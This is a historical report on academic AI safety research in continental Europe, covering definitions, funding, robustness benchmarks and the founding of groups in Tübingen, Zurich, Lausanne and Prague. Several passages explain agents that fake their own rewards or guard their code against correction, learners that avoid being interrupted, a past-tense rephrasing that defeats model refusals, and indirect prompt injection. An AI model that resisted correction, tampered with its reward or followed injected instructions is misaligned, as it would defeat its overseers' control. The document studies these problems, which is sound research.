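# The growth of academic AI safety research in continental Europe

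## What counts as AI safety research, and which Europe is meant

AI safety research is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its largest centres are the San Francisco Bay Area and London, but universities and public institutes in continental Europe also do it, including groups in Tübingen, Stuttgart, Zurich and Paris. Some researchers came to the field from engineering, where they worked on machines that fail when a camera image blurs or the weather changes. Others came because they feared that very capable AI could escape human control. It is hard to tell whether location influenced the problems they chose, because funding, training, computing power, access to companies and laws also vary with location.

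Alignment is the part of the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general AI models. A hub is a place where many safety organisations, funders and AI companies sit close together. The main hubs are London and the Bay Area. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that funders and researchers there often work in the same few buildings and share friends and homes. These ties affect hiring. Alex Altair, who had been choosing members for a new research team, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. If these ties also influence what people work on, a group in Lausanne or Saarbrücken should end up working on different problems.

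### Two traditions

The older tradition treats AI like any other technology that has to work before people can rely on it. Much of this research concerns robustness, a system's ability to keep working on inputs that are noisy or unlike its training data. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep working on inputs chosen to make the system fail. Verification means showing, by tests or proof, that a system meets its specification. Researchers also use methods from safety engineering, the discipline behind safe aircraft, to list hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and reduce the total risk. The tradition also includes work on privacy and fairness. In its 2019 guidelines, the European Union grouped all of this work under the name "trustworthy AI".

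By one measure, most peer-reviewed research on AI safety up to late 2023 was about making systems reliable. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large indexes of academic papers for work on AI that used words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of nearly 2,800 candidates and sorted them into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including whether an AI agent will accept correction and what happens when it can rewrite its own code. The method partly explains this result, because a search for "robust" finds robustness papers, and the review left out web forums and most preprints, where people worried about loss of control tend to publish. The review also stops in November 2023.

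The other tradition starts from the fear that people will build AI far more capable than themselves and then be unable to correct or stop it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the latest *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of a loss-of-control scenario, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many different tasks, such as large language models) sets a lower threshold. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it describes the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

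Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to set out this fear. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes the community that formed around such ideas from the early 2000s. It drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and on longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in such choices. Its members argued on web forums, advised each other on careers, forecast the progress of AI, wrote papers and ran prize competitions. Their money came from a few donors, including the Future Fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which dissolved when FTX went bankrupt in 2022. A larger and steadier donor is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Since January 2024 it has given more than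 $205 million to groups concerned with "transformative AI", according to Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient.

The two traditions have more in common than their quarrels suggest. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning the philosophers' worry into a technical agenda. That agenda had five items:

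- avoiding harmful side effects;
- preventing reward hacking, where a system scores well by a route its designers did not intend;
- supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check;
- letting a system learn by trial and error without doing damage;
- robustness to distributional shift, meaning situations that differ from the training data.

Any reliability engineer would recognise the last of these.

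### A car detector in the snow

A paper from the University of Tübingen shows how much hangs on the definition. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, wanted to know how well software that finds objects in camera images copes with conditions it has not met before, above all in self-driving cars. They took three standard image collections, one of them made up of street scenes, and spoiled the pictures in 15 ways, including snow, fog, blur and noise, at five strengths each. Then they compared a detector's accuracy on the two sets:

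relative performance = average score on spoiled images ÷ score on clean images

On the street scenes, a common detector scored 36.4 on clean images and 12.2 on spoiled ones, so it kept about a third of its performance. The team then added copies of the training pictures repainted in the textures of random artworks, so that the detector would rely less on texture and more on shape. The score on spoiled images rose to 17.2, and the clean score hardly changed. Real weather did less harm than artificial weather. On another set of driving images, a detector trained only on clear-weather pictures kept 85% of its performance on snowy ones and nearly all of it on rainy ones, though the team notes that many of the "rainy" pictures show little more than a wet road.

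Under a broad definition this is plainly AI safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and a car that cannot see in snow is a very direct source of harm. The definition in ETO's *How we define AI safety* also covers it, since noise and corruption in input data are on the list of topics. (ETO is the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, and its definition underlies a widely available set of publication counts.)

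Two narrower definitions exclude the paper. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) concerns catastrophes that would permanently and drastically cut short humanity's potential, which a pile-up on a snowy motorway would not do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) covers general-purpose AI and explicitly excludes self-driving cars, however severe the crash.

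Counts of people can miss those who do safety research without the label. The Tübingen team borrowed its 15 kinds of damage from an earlier benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich. Hendrycks now directs the Center for AI Safety, which is listed in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a narrow count that found 70 technical safety organisations and about 600 full-time staff worldwide. The list includes no group at Tübingen, ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne or CISPA, the information-security centre in Saarbrücken. The two benchmark teams did closely related work, but the count includes only the organisation Hendrycks went on to run. Under the post, a commenter who does technical safety research at a university raised this objection to counting only people at safety organisations, and the post's author agreed.

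Continental Europe can therefore seem to have almost no AI safety research or a lot of it, depending on how narrowly the field is defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that the definition matters because a field's borders affect who counts as an expert, whose concerns reach policymakers and what funders will consider. The broad definition is the better starting point for a history of European work because it does not exclude half the candidates in advance. The narrow one is still necessary for asking about alignment in particular, and a count is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

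Even the broad count could understate Europe's research, because ETO excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning and covers only papers in English. ETO sorts papers with a classifier that imitates the judgements of Georgetown staff, and it calls the resulting figures estimates. Definitions of AI safety also change. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), safety researchers have responded to their critics by including technical governance and system safety. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), however, narrowed the scope of the second *International AI Safety Report*, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the 2025 edition had covered.

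### Where the boundary runs

In this report, continental Europe means the EU's mainland members, Switzerland and Norway. It excludes the United Kingdom because London is one of the hubs the continent has to be compared with, and Ireland because it is in the EU but not on the mainland.

This report includes Switzerland because the question is about location, and Zurich is less than 200 kilometres from Tübingen. Switzerland is not an EU member, and EU law does not bind it as it binds Germany. Official lists also separate it from the EU. The advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, for example, has separate nominees from each. Comparing two university groups that close together, one inside the EU and one outside, gives some chance of telling the effect of law from the effect of place.

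Published figures rarely match the boundaries of continental Europe. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) charts papers for the EU as a whole, so its total includes Irish papers but excludes those from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL.

### What would show that place mattered

Geography matters if researchers in different places study different problems even after one allows for funder, training, computing resources, company access and law. The Tübingen paper shows how easily the effect of funding can be mistaken for the effect of location. Its acknowledgements suggest that its interest in cars came from its funding rather than from Tübingen's location in the part of Germany that builds Mercedes and Porsche cars. Two authors had money from a German Research Foundation programme on "Cooperatively Interacting Automobiles". Others had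 support from the German research ministry and from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, so some of the funding was American.

Training can mislead in the same way. Researchers often keep working on the problems their supervisors gave them, and a programme such as MATS, which pairs people new to alignment research with mentors, can pass the same problems to students from anywhere. The donors behind the second tradition also pay for much of this training, so the influence of training is hard to separate from that of funding.

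Transformer estimates that training a frontier model in 2025 takes hundreds of millions of dollars and more than 100,000 specialised chips. No university has those resources, whether in Europe or the United States. If European academics avoid questions that need enormous models, the reason may be that they are academics, so the fair comparison is with American universities, not companies in San Francisco. Access to the companies' models is a similar problem. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join industry to work on the best systems, although some employees report little more access than academics have.

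The argument that law has encouraged AI safety research in Europe rests so far on a plausible guess. Toner and Acharya found the EU a close second to the United States in research on interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside a model. They suggested that the EU's data-protection law may have helped, since it might require companies to explain automated decisions. They did not test this, and lawyers dispute whether the law creates such a duty.

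The best evidence that geography matters would be pairs of groups that match on all five counts but still choose different problems, with the same split recurring across pairs. Neighbours who choose different problems would be evidence against it, and there is already a hint of this. Hagendorff, at the University of Stuttgart, some thirty kilometres from Tübingen, lists alignment, scheming (a model pursuing hidden aims) and resistance to being shut down among the problems in *Exploring AI Safety Research*. Maksym Andriushchenko, of the Tübingen institute in ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning research units, led a chapter of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Both traditions therefore exist in the same part of Germany. But large language models became prominent between the snow paper and that report, so the contrast may have more to do with the date than with the place.

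The available evidence is of eight kinds, each with its own blind spot:

- Early papers show when a group took up a problem, but seldom why.
- Founding documents show what the founders promised to study, which may differ from what they went on to do.
- Grant records show who paid and for what stated purpose, but not whether the work would have happened anyway.
- Publication counts show how much work came from where under a given definition, and nothing about its quality or motive.
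- The research itself shows which problems people worked on and with what tools, but not the projects they dropped.
- Careers show who trained where and who joined which company, but not which ideas moved with them.
- Official records show what regulators asked for and whom they consulted, but not whether any researcher changed course as a result.
- Comparisons between places come closest to a test of geography, but no two places differ in location alone.

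## Early papers and meetings before 2020

Some of the earliest continental work on very capable AI tried to define exactly what a perfectly intelligent machine would be, and had little to do with safety. In April 2000 Marcus Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined an older theory of how to make decisions when the odds are known with another of how to learn the odds from experience. The resulting ideal agent was later named AIXI. Hutter gave a street address in Munich, but research on the idea was soon based at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence (IDSIA), near Lugano in Switzerland. Hutter's doctoral student Shane Legg spent four years there working on the theory. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) worked out what such agents can and cannot do, and closed by asking whether anyone should build them.

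### An ideal reward-maximiser

An agent, in this theory, is anything that takes actions and receives observations in return. Part of each observation is a reward, a number that marks how well things are going, and the agent's task is to collect as much of it as possible. If the agent knew how its surroundings worked, this would be a matter of calculation. AIXI starts without that knowledge, and at every step it goes through the same procedure:

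1. List every computer program that could be producing the observations.
2. Strike out the programs that contradict anything observed so far.
3. Give each remaining program a weight of 2^(−length in bits), so that a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.
4. For each possible action, take the weighted average of the future rewards that these programs predict, assuming the best choices from then on.
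5. Take the action with the highest average, observe what happens, and start again.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, credits Epicurus with the advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and Ockham with the preference for simple ones. No computer can carry out the full procedure that combines these ideas, because it would need unlimited computing power. Simplified versions can run, and Hutter reports that one learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

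The theoretical agent AIXI cannot be built, but it is still useful for thinking about safety. When a real system misbehaves, its designers can hope that a more intelligent one would not. If AIXI misbehaves, a lack of intelligence can't be the cause, so the fault must lie in its goal or in how it is connected to the world.

Legg's thesis is only marginally safety research, even under a broad definition. Its first six chapters deal with intelligence and learning, and the seventh and last includes a section of about three pages headed "Is building intelligent machines a good idea?" The Swiss National Science Foundation funded the research through two ordinary public science grants, and Legg thanked it for supporting the kind of "blue-sky research" that many funders refuse.

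### Agents that deceive themselves

At a 2011 conference in Mountain View, California, Mark Ring of IDSIA and Laurent Orseau of AgroParisTech in Paris asked what an agent modelled on AIXI would do if it could tamper with its own senses (*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau 2011). Orseau was one of the colleagues Legg had thanked in the thesis.

Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent that can change any observation before it reaches the agent. The agent writes the box's program. They then compared four agents that choose actions in the same way but have different goals.

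| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Total reward | Sets its reward to the maximum for good |
| Goal seeker | Reaching a goal quickly, judged by its observations | Forges the observations that mark success |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge seeker | What it learns about its environment | Avoids constant use, because its own forgeries teach it nothing |

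For the reinforcement learner the argument takes a few lines. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), even on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay full reward. The first figure overtakes the second once

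p > 1 / (2 − r)

If the agent can earn an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it switches to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. A higher average delays the switch, but if the average is below 1, the agent still switches once it is confident enough. Ring and Orseau compare this to drug use, except that the agent can still reason and receive information from the world.

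In the second half of the paper, the environment can also read and rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case where the code either stays intact or turns into a "simpleton" that receives no reward. An agent with a working delusion box gets full reward at every step until its code changes, and nothing afterwards, so its best plan is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its code unchanged. Such an agent would have to guard against people who might want to correct its code, among other dangers, though the paper does not say this explicitly.

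Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" with "arguments" because not all of them have full proofs. The equivalence with a survival agent holds for an agent that already knows how its environment works, and they extend it to learning agents by plausible reasoning. Their weakest conclusion is that a knowledge seeker may be the best design for a general AI. Such an agent does not fool itself, but nothing in its goal protects people it might experiment on.

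*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* offers another remedy, which Bill Hibbard developed. It defines the agent's goal over its model of the world instead of its raw inputs. An agent that cares about its health, as it currently understands health, has no reason to fake those inputs. The remedy requires an accurate model, and the paper acknowledges that an agent with a badly wrong one, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, has more urgent problems than self-deception.

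### Interrupting two learners

By 2016 Orseau was at Google DeepMind in London and working with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford on a related fault. A learning agent that loses reward when people stop it may learn to avoid being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if it learns to do the task as well as it would have without the interruptions. Installing the "big red button" that newspapers wrote about is easy compared with training an agent that does not learn to keep people away from it.

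*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues in Lausanne, extended safe interruptibility to several agents learning at once. Its example is two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam's in front and Bob's behind. Adam often brakes by hand, which slows both cars down, but never when Bob's car is too close. Bob's car learns that a small penalty for tailgating is better than being held up. When it snows and Adam needs to brake, he doesn't dare because Bob's car is too close. A guarantee that covers each car separately does not help, because nobody ever interrupted Bob's car.

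The original definition relies on each agent learning the best policy. With several learners, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and they may never settle down. The EPFL team therefore looked at individual learning steps. Each agent keeps a table of estimates, known as Q-values, of the reward that an action will eventually bring in a given situation. Their "dynamic safe interruptibility" has two requirements:

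- Interruptions can become almost certain, and the agents still try every combination of actions in every situation infinitely often.
- Given the current estimates, the situation and the action, the probability of each possible new estimate does not depend on how often interruptions happen.

The first requirement means the agents must keep experimenting for a very long time. In one schedule that works, the share of random actions shrinks only as fast as 1/log(t), where t is the number of steps so far. The second requirement rules out some common learning methods. Q-learning meets it because it updates from the best available next action. The standard version of SARSA, another common method, does not, because it updates from the next action actually taken, which a person may have forced on the agent.

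With such a schedule and a suitable learning rule, the team proved that agents which see each other's actions are safely interruptible in the new sense. Agents that see only their own actions are not, and the proof uses a game small enough to work through by hand. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both get a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Suppose that B currently prefers 1 but acts at random a fifth of the time. An operator forces A to play 0 and B to play 1, each with probability θ. When A plays 0, B matches only if nobody interrupts it, it happens to act at random, and it picks 0:

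probability of a reward = (0.2 / 2) × (1 − θ)

Without interruptions, A's choice of 0 is rewarded 10% of the time, but when θ is 0.9, it is rewarded only 1% of the time. A observes only its own action, so when an operator interrupts B, A learns a value for 0 that is much too low. If A could also observe B's action, it would learn a value of 1 when both play 0 and a value of 0 when A plays 0 and B plays 1. Interruptions would then change how often each case occurs, but not the value A learns for it.

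El Mhamdi and colleagues solve the blind agents' problem by sending every agent a signal when any agent is interrupted. The agents discard those steps and learn from the rest, where the figure for A is again 10%. This works because the chance of an interruption depends on the situation and the actions, not on the outcome. If an operator's interruptions removed every step that led to a particular place, the agents would conclude that it was unreachable.

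The guarantee covers only tables of estimates in a finite, fully visible world, which is narrower than the example of the cars suggests. The team left neural networks for later work. Interruptions can still influence which stable outcome the agents reach, because they make some situations more common in training.

The EPFL team in Lausanne took up the problem from a paper by researchers in London and Oxford. They also cited a post on an online forum for agent foundations, a theoretical branch of alignment research. Their own contribution drew partly on distributed computing. They treat a malicious driver as a "Byzantine" operator, that field's term for a participant who may behave in the worst possible way. This contribution seems to reflect the influence of their discipline more than geography.

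### Gothenburg, Prague and a hostel in Gran Canaria

More people encountered these ideas through meetings than through the papers. In September and October 2017, the mathematician Olle Häggström and the futures researcher Anders Sandberg ran a guest programme on existential risk at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg. Häggström (2019) recalls in *Our special issue on existential risk to humanity is now published* that the visitors' daily seminars tended to last for hours. AI was one of many subjects. Sandberg (2017) lists 13 talks at the opening workshop, of which four had AI in the title, while others covered food after a catastrophe and the apparent absence of aliens. One theme that Sandberg picked out concerned AI alignment. Armstrong, one of the speakers, argued that behaviour alone is not enough to establish what a person values, so a machine that watches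 people could reach several incompatible conclusions about what they want.

The programme produced ten papers in the journal *Foresight*. Judging by the titles that CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, lists first, they were mostly about catastrophe in general, including one on islands as refuges. Häggström and Rhodes (2019), in *Guest Editorial*, conceded that the study of existential risk was not yet an academic discipline. The programme did have a lasting effect in Gothenburg. Häggström stayed there, and according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Olle Häggström*, he moved much of his attention from probability theory to AI safety and related subjects. Engineers in the reliability tradition were meeting separately. CPS-VO's *WAISE 2018* announces a first workshop on AI safety engineering, held alongside the SAFECOMP conference, on topics such as liability for accidents involving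 autonomous cars.

Marek Rosa used money from video games to found GoodAI, a Prague company meant to develop general AI, after the success of his game Space Engineers. Rosa (2017) announced workshops on how to avoid a race between AI developers, out of concern that competitors in a hurry would neglect safety. In *Launch of “Solving the AI Race” round of the General AI Challenge*, Rosa (2018) offered $15,000 for ideas. The contest drew 59 entries. In *Solving the AI Race finalists*, Rosa (2018) named six winners and invited them to Prague, where more than 500 people attended GoodAI's conference on human-level AI that August. This was policy work by a company, and the contest did not ask for technical research. Rosa now describes his focus as games and autonomous agents, including swarms of drones. Prague's university research group on alignment started later and had separate origins.

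The AI Safety Camp had no permanent location. Linda Linsefors started it at an effective-altruism conference in London in November 2017 because she wanted other people to do research with. The volunteers who joined her first considered Berlin or the UK, but chose Gran Canaria, a Spanish island off the coast of Africa, because it was cheap and sunny and they had contacts there. They accepted 25 of the 32 applicants, and 21 could come. After about six weeks of online preparation, five teams spent ten days in a hostel in April 2018, working on projects they had chosen themselves.

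The first camp cost €11,572. Donors included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, the Centre for Effective Altruism and two members of the Linsefors family. The American alignment researcher Paul Christiano funded one team to continue its work, another team was writing a paper, and at least two participants changed their career plans towards AI safety. Many of the others had already decided to work on AI safety, as the organisers intended. They did not want to persuade researchers in neighbouring fields that alignment mattered, so the camp could strengthen the existing community but was unlikely to bring in a group like the one at EPFL. The second camp took place in Prague that October, with help from Czech effective altruists, and the organisers planned the third for Blackpool in England.

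### Leaving for London

The Foundational Research Institute dates from July 2013. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, Brian Tomasik held a Facebook poll that month to name an organisation that would study future suffering. The institute came to focus mainly on "s-risks", futures that contain suffering on an astronomical scale, including suffering that advanced AI might cause. It worked with an effective-altruism group in Basel, Switzerland, which became the Effective Altruism Foundation. The institute moved twice, and the foundation's *Our plans for 2017* reports that a new headquarters opened in Berlin in 2016. For 2018 the foundation gave the institute a budget of about 318,000 Swiss francs and between five and nine full-time posts.

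In 2019 the headquarters moved to London, and in March 2020 the institute became the Center on Long-Term Risk. Its *Our plans for 2020* (2019) explains that the move would make it easier to attract and keep staff and to work with researchers in London and Oxford. The team of six gave up free office space and a cheaper city, and some supporters complained that nobody seemed to have thought the move through. That year's workshops suggest that the team hoped for more contact with leading institutes and AI companies. The Berlin workshop was for junior researchers, while the Bay Area workshop drew 21 people from such organizations, including DeepMind and OpenAI.

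Legg had left much earlier. After his 2008 doctorate, he was a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, according to a Lecture List notice for a talk in which he again asked whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea. He went on to co-found DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Orseau left Paris for DeepMind sometime between 2011 and 2016.

Two people and one small institute in about eleven years are too few to show a general drain towards London. Estimating a rate would require counting everyone on the continent who worked on these problems, including little-known researchers who stayed, and they are harder to find than well-known people who left. Some researchers moved elsewhere or stayed where they were. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) already lists Hutter's address as Canberra, and Häggström and Rosa did not move. The cases are also not independent.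 Legg and Orseau knew each other by 2008, so a personal connection could explain Orseau's move as well as anything about London could.

In each case, work on the problem came before the move to London, so London cannot have prompted the interest. In Lugano, Legg was asking whether it was wise to build superintelligence, and in Paris, Orseau was writing about agents that escape their designers' intentions. The institute in Berlin already planned to study how conflicts between AI systems might cause suffering, which became the subject of its London research agenda. The main author of that agenda was a doctoral student in North Carolina.

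## Founding records: how the research groups began

Between 2019 and 2025, at least eight groups that now do AI safety research started work in continental Europe, along with two networks. Some began when a university or institute hired a specialist in machine learning or computer security who later turned to AI safety. Others began with people who were already worried about very capable AI and needed somewhere to work on the problem. A group's location doesn't necessarily influence which problems it studies. A university may hire a specialist for other reasons and get safety research by accident, and founders who arrive with a research agenda have often formed it elsewhere.

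The sizes in this table come from different years, mostly from the groups' current pages, so they do not show how large each group was when it started.

| Start | Group or network | Host | Founder or head | Size, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (appointment) | Theory of Machine Learning Laboratory | EPFL, Lausanne | Nicolas Flammarion | |
| Probably 2022 | SPY Lab | ETH Zurich | Florian Tramèr | |
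| June 2022 (announcement) | Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS) | Charles University, Prague | Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak | 6 researchers |
| September 2022 | ELSA (network) | Coordinated by CISPA, Saarbrücken | Mario Fritz | 26 members, later 41 |
| January 2023 | AI Safety group | University of Stuttgart | Thilo Hagendorff | 2 doctoral posts advertised |
| April 2023 | ENAIS (network) | None | Volunteers | |
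| October 2023 | Safety- and Efficiency-aligned Learning | ELLIS Institute Tübingen and Max Planck Institute | Jonas Geiping | 5 doctoral students, 1 engineer |
| March or May 2024 | CeSIA | EffiSciences, Paris | Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie | 8 employees, 3 freelancers |
| September 2025 | AI Safety and Alignment | ELLIS Institute Tübingen and Max Planck Institute | Maksym Andriushchenko | 4 doctoral students |
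| October 2025 | COMPASS | ELLIS Institute Tübingen and Max Planck Institute | Sahar Abdelnabi | |
| Date unclear | EuroSafeAI | Launched in Zurich | | |

### Lausanne and Zurich hire two professors

In 2019 the governing board that appoints professors at both EPFL and ETH Zurich made Flammarion a tenure-track assistant professor at EPFL. EPFL's announcement, *Two IC professors appointed* (2019), praised his research on sampling procedures, which draw random examples from a complicated distribution, and described the topic as increasingly important and one of the university's strategic directions. It did not mention harm from AI. A job advertisement, *Postdoctoral Positions at EPFL in Theoretical Machine Learning* (2020), lists sampling and optimisation among the lab's topics, "as well as robust machine learning and statistics". Of these topics, only robustness clearly falls under even a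 broad definition of AI safety.

The board promoted Flammarion to associate professor in 2026. His research had changed with the technology, and according to EPFL (2026) he was by then trying to give AI language models a solid scientific basis, so that they would be cheaper, more efficient, and "secure and reliable". The university still did not describe this work as safety research.

Florian Tramèr was finishing a doctorate at Stanford on attacks against machine-learning systems when the ETH Board appointed him professor at ETH Zurich in September 2021. He had also studied the security of cryptocurrencies and of ad blockers that work by looking at the page. According to the board's *22 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2021), it chose him because the computer science department needed better links between its research in IT security and in machine learning. He spent a year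 at Google Brain before starting at ETH, according to Foresight Institute's *Florian Tramer*, so his group in Zurich probably began in 2022.

The group's name, SPY Lab, stands for Secure and Private AI. Its members design attacks to find out how badly a system can perform in the worst case, and the lab says the aim is to "understand and improve its safety". In the Future of Life Institute's *Florian Tramer*, Tramèr explains why he cares about preventing existential catastrophes. He argues that AI systems can go from nearly useless to widely usable in a very short time. Since nobody can predict which abilities will appear next, he thinks researchers should look for threats before they arrive. A security researcher could reach this view without any contact with the longtermist community, because security research also means looking for attacks before someone uses them.

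The American philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences has since listed both professors under a programme called "AI Safety Science", on its pages *Nicolas Flammarion* and *Florian Tramèr*. Both pages give the location as "USA", presumably by default, so using them to count researchers by country would understate Switzerland's total.

The appointment notices are weak evidence of the candidates' motives. Each contains only a few sentences of praise from a press office, which may have left out a candidate's strong interest in safety. The notices are better evidence about the employers, who hired for work in optimisation and in security and gave no reason related to Swiss law or industry.

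### An endowment in Tübingen

The ELLIS Institute Tübingen opened in July 2023, funded mainly by a €100 million endowment from the Hector Foundation. It is part of the ELLIS initiative and was founded to bring strong machine-learning researchers to the town and give them good conditions for basic research. The plan was for up to 15 group leaders under Bernhard Schölkopf as director.

Two of the first four principal investigators at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen worked on problems covered by a broad definition of AI safety. Wieland Brendel, who had led research groups in Tübingen, studied robust machine vision. Geiping, who trained as a mathematician, had been a postdoctoral researcher in Maryland. Tübingen AI Center's *First Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen gGmbH as Hector-Endowed Fellows* describes his main interest as what optimisation means for designing secure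 and private systems. The other two worked on algorithms in society and on the mathematics of training large models.

Geiping's group studies a wide range of questions, including data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data, and how to hide a mark in machine-made text so that software can recognise it later. The group also asks, in ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Safety- and Efficiency- aligned Learning*, "Can we ever make these models 'safe', and how do we define this?" Half of its programme is about efficiency, including whether strong models can be trained with little computing power, which is a sensible subject for any university group that cannot afford to train a frontier model. The group connects the two halves by studying how making a model run more efficiently affects its safety.

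In 2025 the institute hired three more group leaders, two of them for safety. Andriushchenko started on 1 September and Abdelnabi on 1 October. According to Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*, Andriushchenko's group wants to reduce risks from general-purpose models and is most interested in aligning autonomous agents built on large language models. It also plans to test models rigorously, inform the public about their risks, and study how they generalise from their training.

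Andriushchenko had written his doctoral thesis in Flammarion's laboratory. In *AI Safety and Alignment Group*, the slides for a talk in Tübingen, Andriushchenko (2025) divides his path to alignment into a doctorate on robustness and generalisation, two years on the safety of large language models, and his current work on the "science of AI safety". One slide shows a picture that a model labels a cat with 92% confidence. After a change too small to notice, the model labels it a vending machine with 99% confidence. He then argues that the guardrails of language models are brittle in a similar way. A company may train its model to refuse harmful requests, for example, but the refusals may not hold when a user puts the same request in the past tense.

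In both failures, training teaches a model to behave correctly on a set of examples, and an attacker looks for an input close to those examples on which the model fails. The work is called robustness research when the behaviour is naming an object, though many people call it alignment when the model is supposed to refuse to help with a crime. A researcher can therefore move between the two fields without changing method, which helps explain why an institute that set out to hire machine-learning talent ended up with alignment groups.

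Funding may have helped too. Open Philanthropy, a donor from the tradition concerned with losing control of AI, was already supporting Andriushchenko's doctoral research on robustness in Lausanne, as was Google.

Abdelnabi came from computer security. She did her doctorate at CISPA under Mario Fritz, then worked at Microsoft in Cambridge. One of her papers was the first to identify indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. Her new group, COMPASS, still studies attacks. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Cooperative Machine Intelligence for People-Aligned Safe Systems* also lists among the group's topics situational awareness and "(deceptive) alignment", the possibility that a model behaves well in training while it pursues other goals. Those ideas come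 from the forum discussions of the loss-of-control tradition. By 2025, a mainstream German institute was advertising them alongside attacks on software as topics for a security researcher's group.

The three safety groups were a small part of the Tübingen AI Center. According to the centre's *Our team consists of 25 research groups with more than 300 scientists*, it also covers fields such as neuroscience and clinical research. Tübingen provided posts, money and colleagues, but the researchers brought their research problems with them. The hiring notices do not connect those problems to anything local, including the car industry, which helped fund the earlier snow benchmark.

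### Saarbrücken and a network with Europe in its aim

ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, began on 1 September 2022 as a network of 26 research institutions and companies, coordinated by Fritz at CISPA. Its members wanted to serve industry in line with "our European understanding of Trustworthy, Secure, and Safe AI", according to the mission quoted in *ELSA* (Angelov, 2026). CISPA reports that Fritz said at the first meeting that the members wanted the use of AI in Europe to be legal, ethical, secure and safe.

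ELSA built on ELLIS and opened no new laboratory of its own. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Max Planck Society were founding members, and so were four British institutions. Theobald, in *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center*, describes three research programmes, each with a technical challenge:

- For technical robustness and security, members were to develop guarantees and certificates of robustness.
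- For privacy, they were to let several parties train a model together without exposing their data.
- For human agency and oversight, they were to develop ways for people to control AI systems and use them ethically.

A certificate of robustness is a mathematical proof about a particular input. A model f has a certificate of radius r at an input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

The double bars measure the size of the change. If the condition holds, no change up to size r will alter the model's answer. A larger change may still alter it, and so may a simple rotation of the picture, because rotation changes a great many pixels at once. A certificate also does not show that the original answer was right. A similar condition for alignment is much harder to state, because nobody has defined "pursues the goals its designers intend" for every possible input.

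The three programmes closely follow the first three of the seven requirements in the EU's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI, which are human oversight, technical robustness, and privacy. The word "lighthouse" also comes from the European Commission, whose funding call was titled "European Network of AI Excellence Centres: Pillars of the European AI lighthouse", according to University of Cagliari's *ELSA Project*. Applicants for public money have good reason to use the funder's words. The resemblance therefore shows that EU policy shaped how these researchers described their work, but not whether it changed what they did, since many of them would have worked on robustness and privacy anyway.

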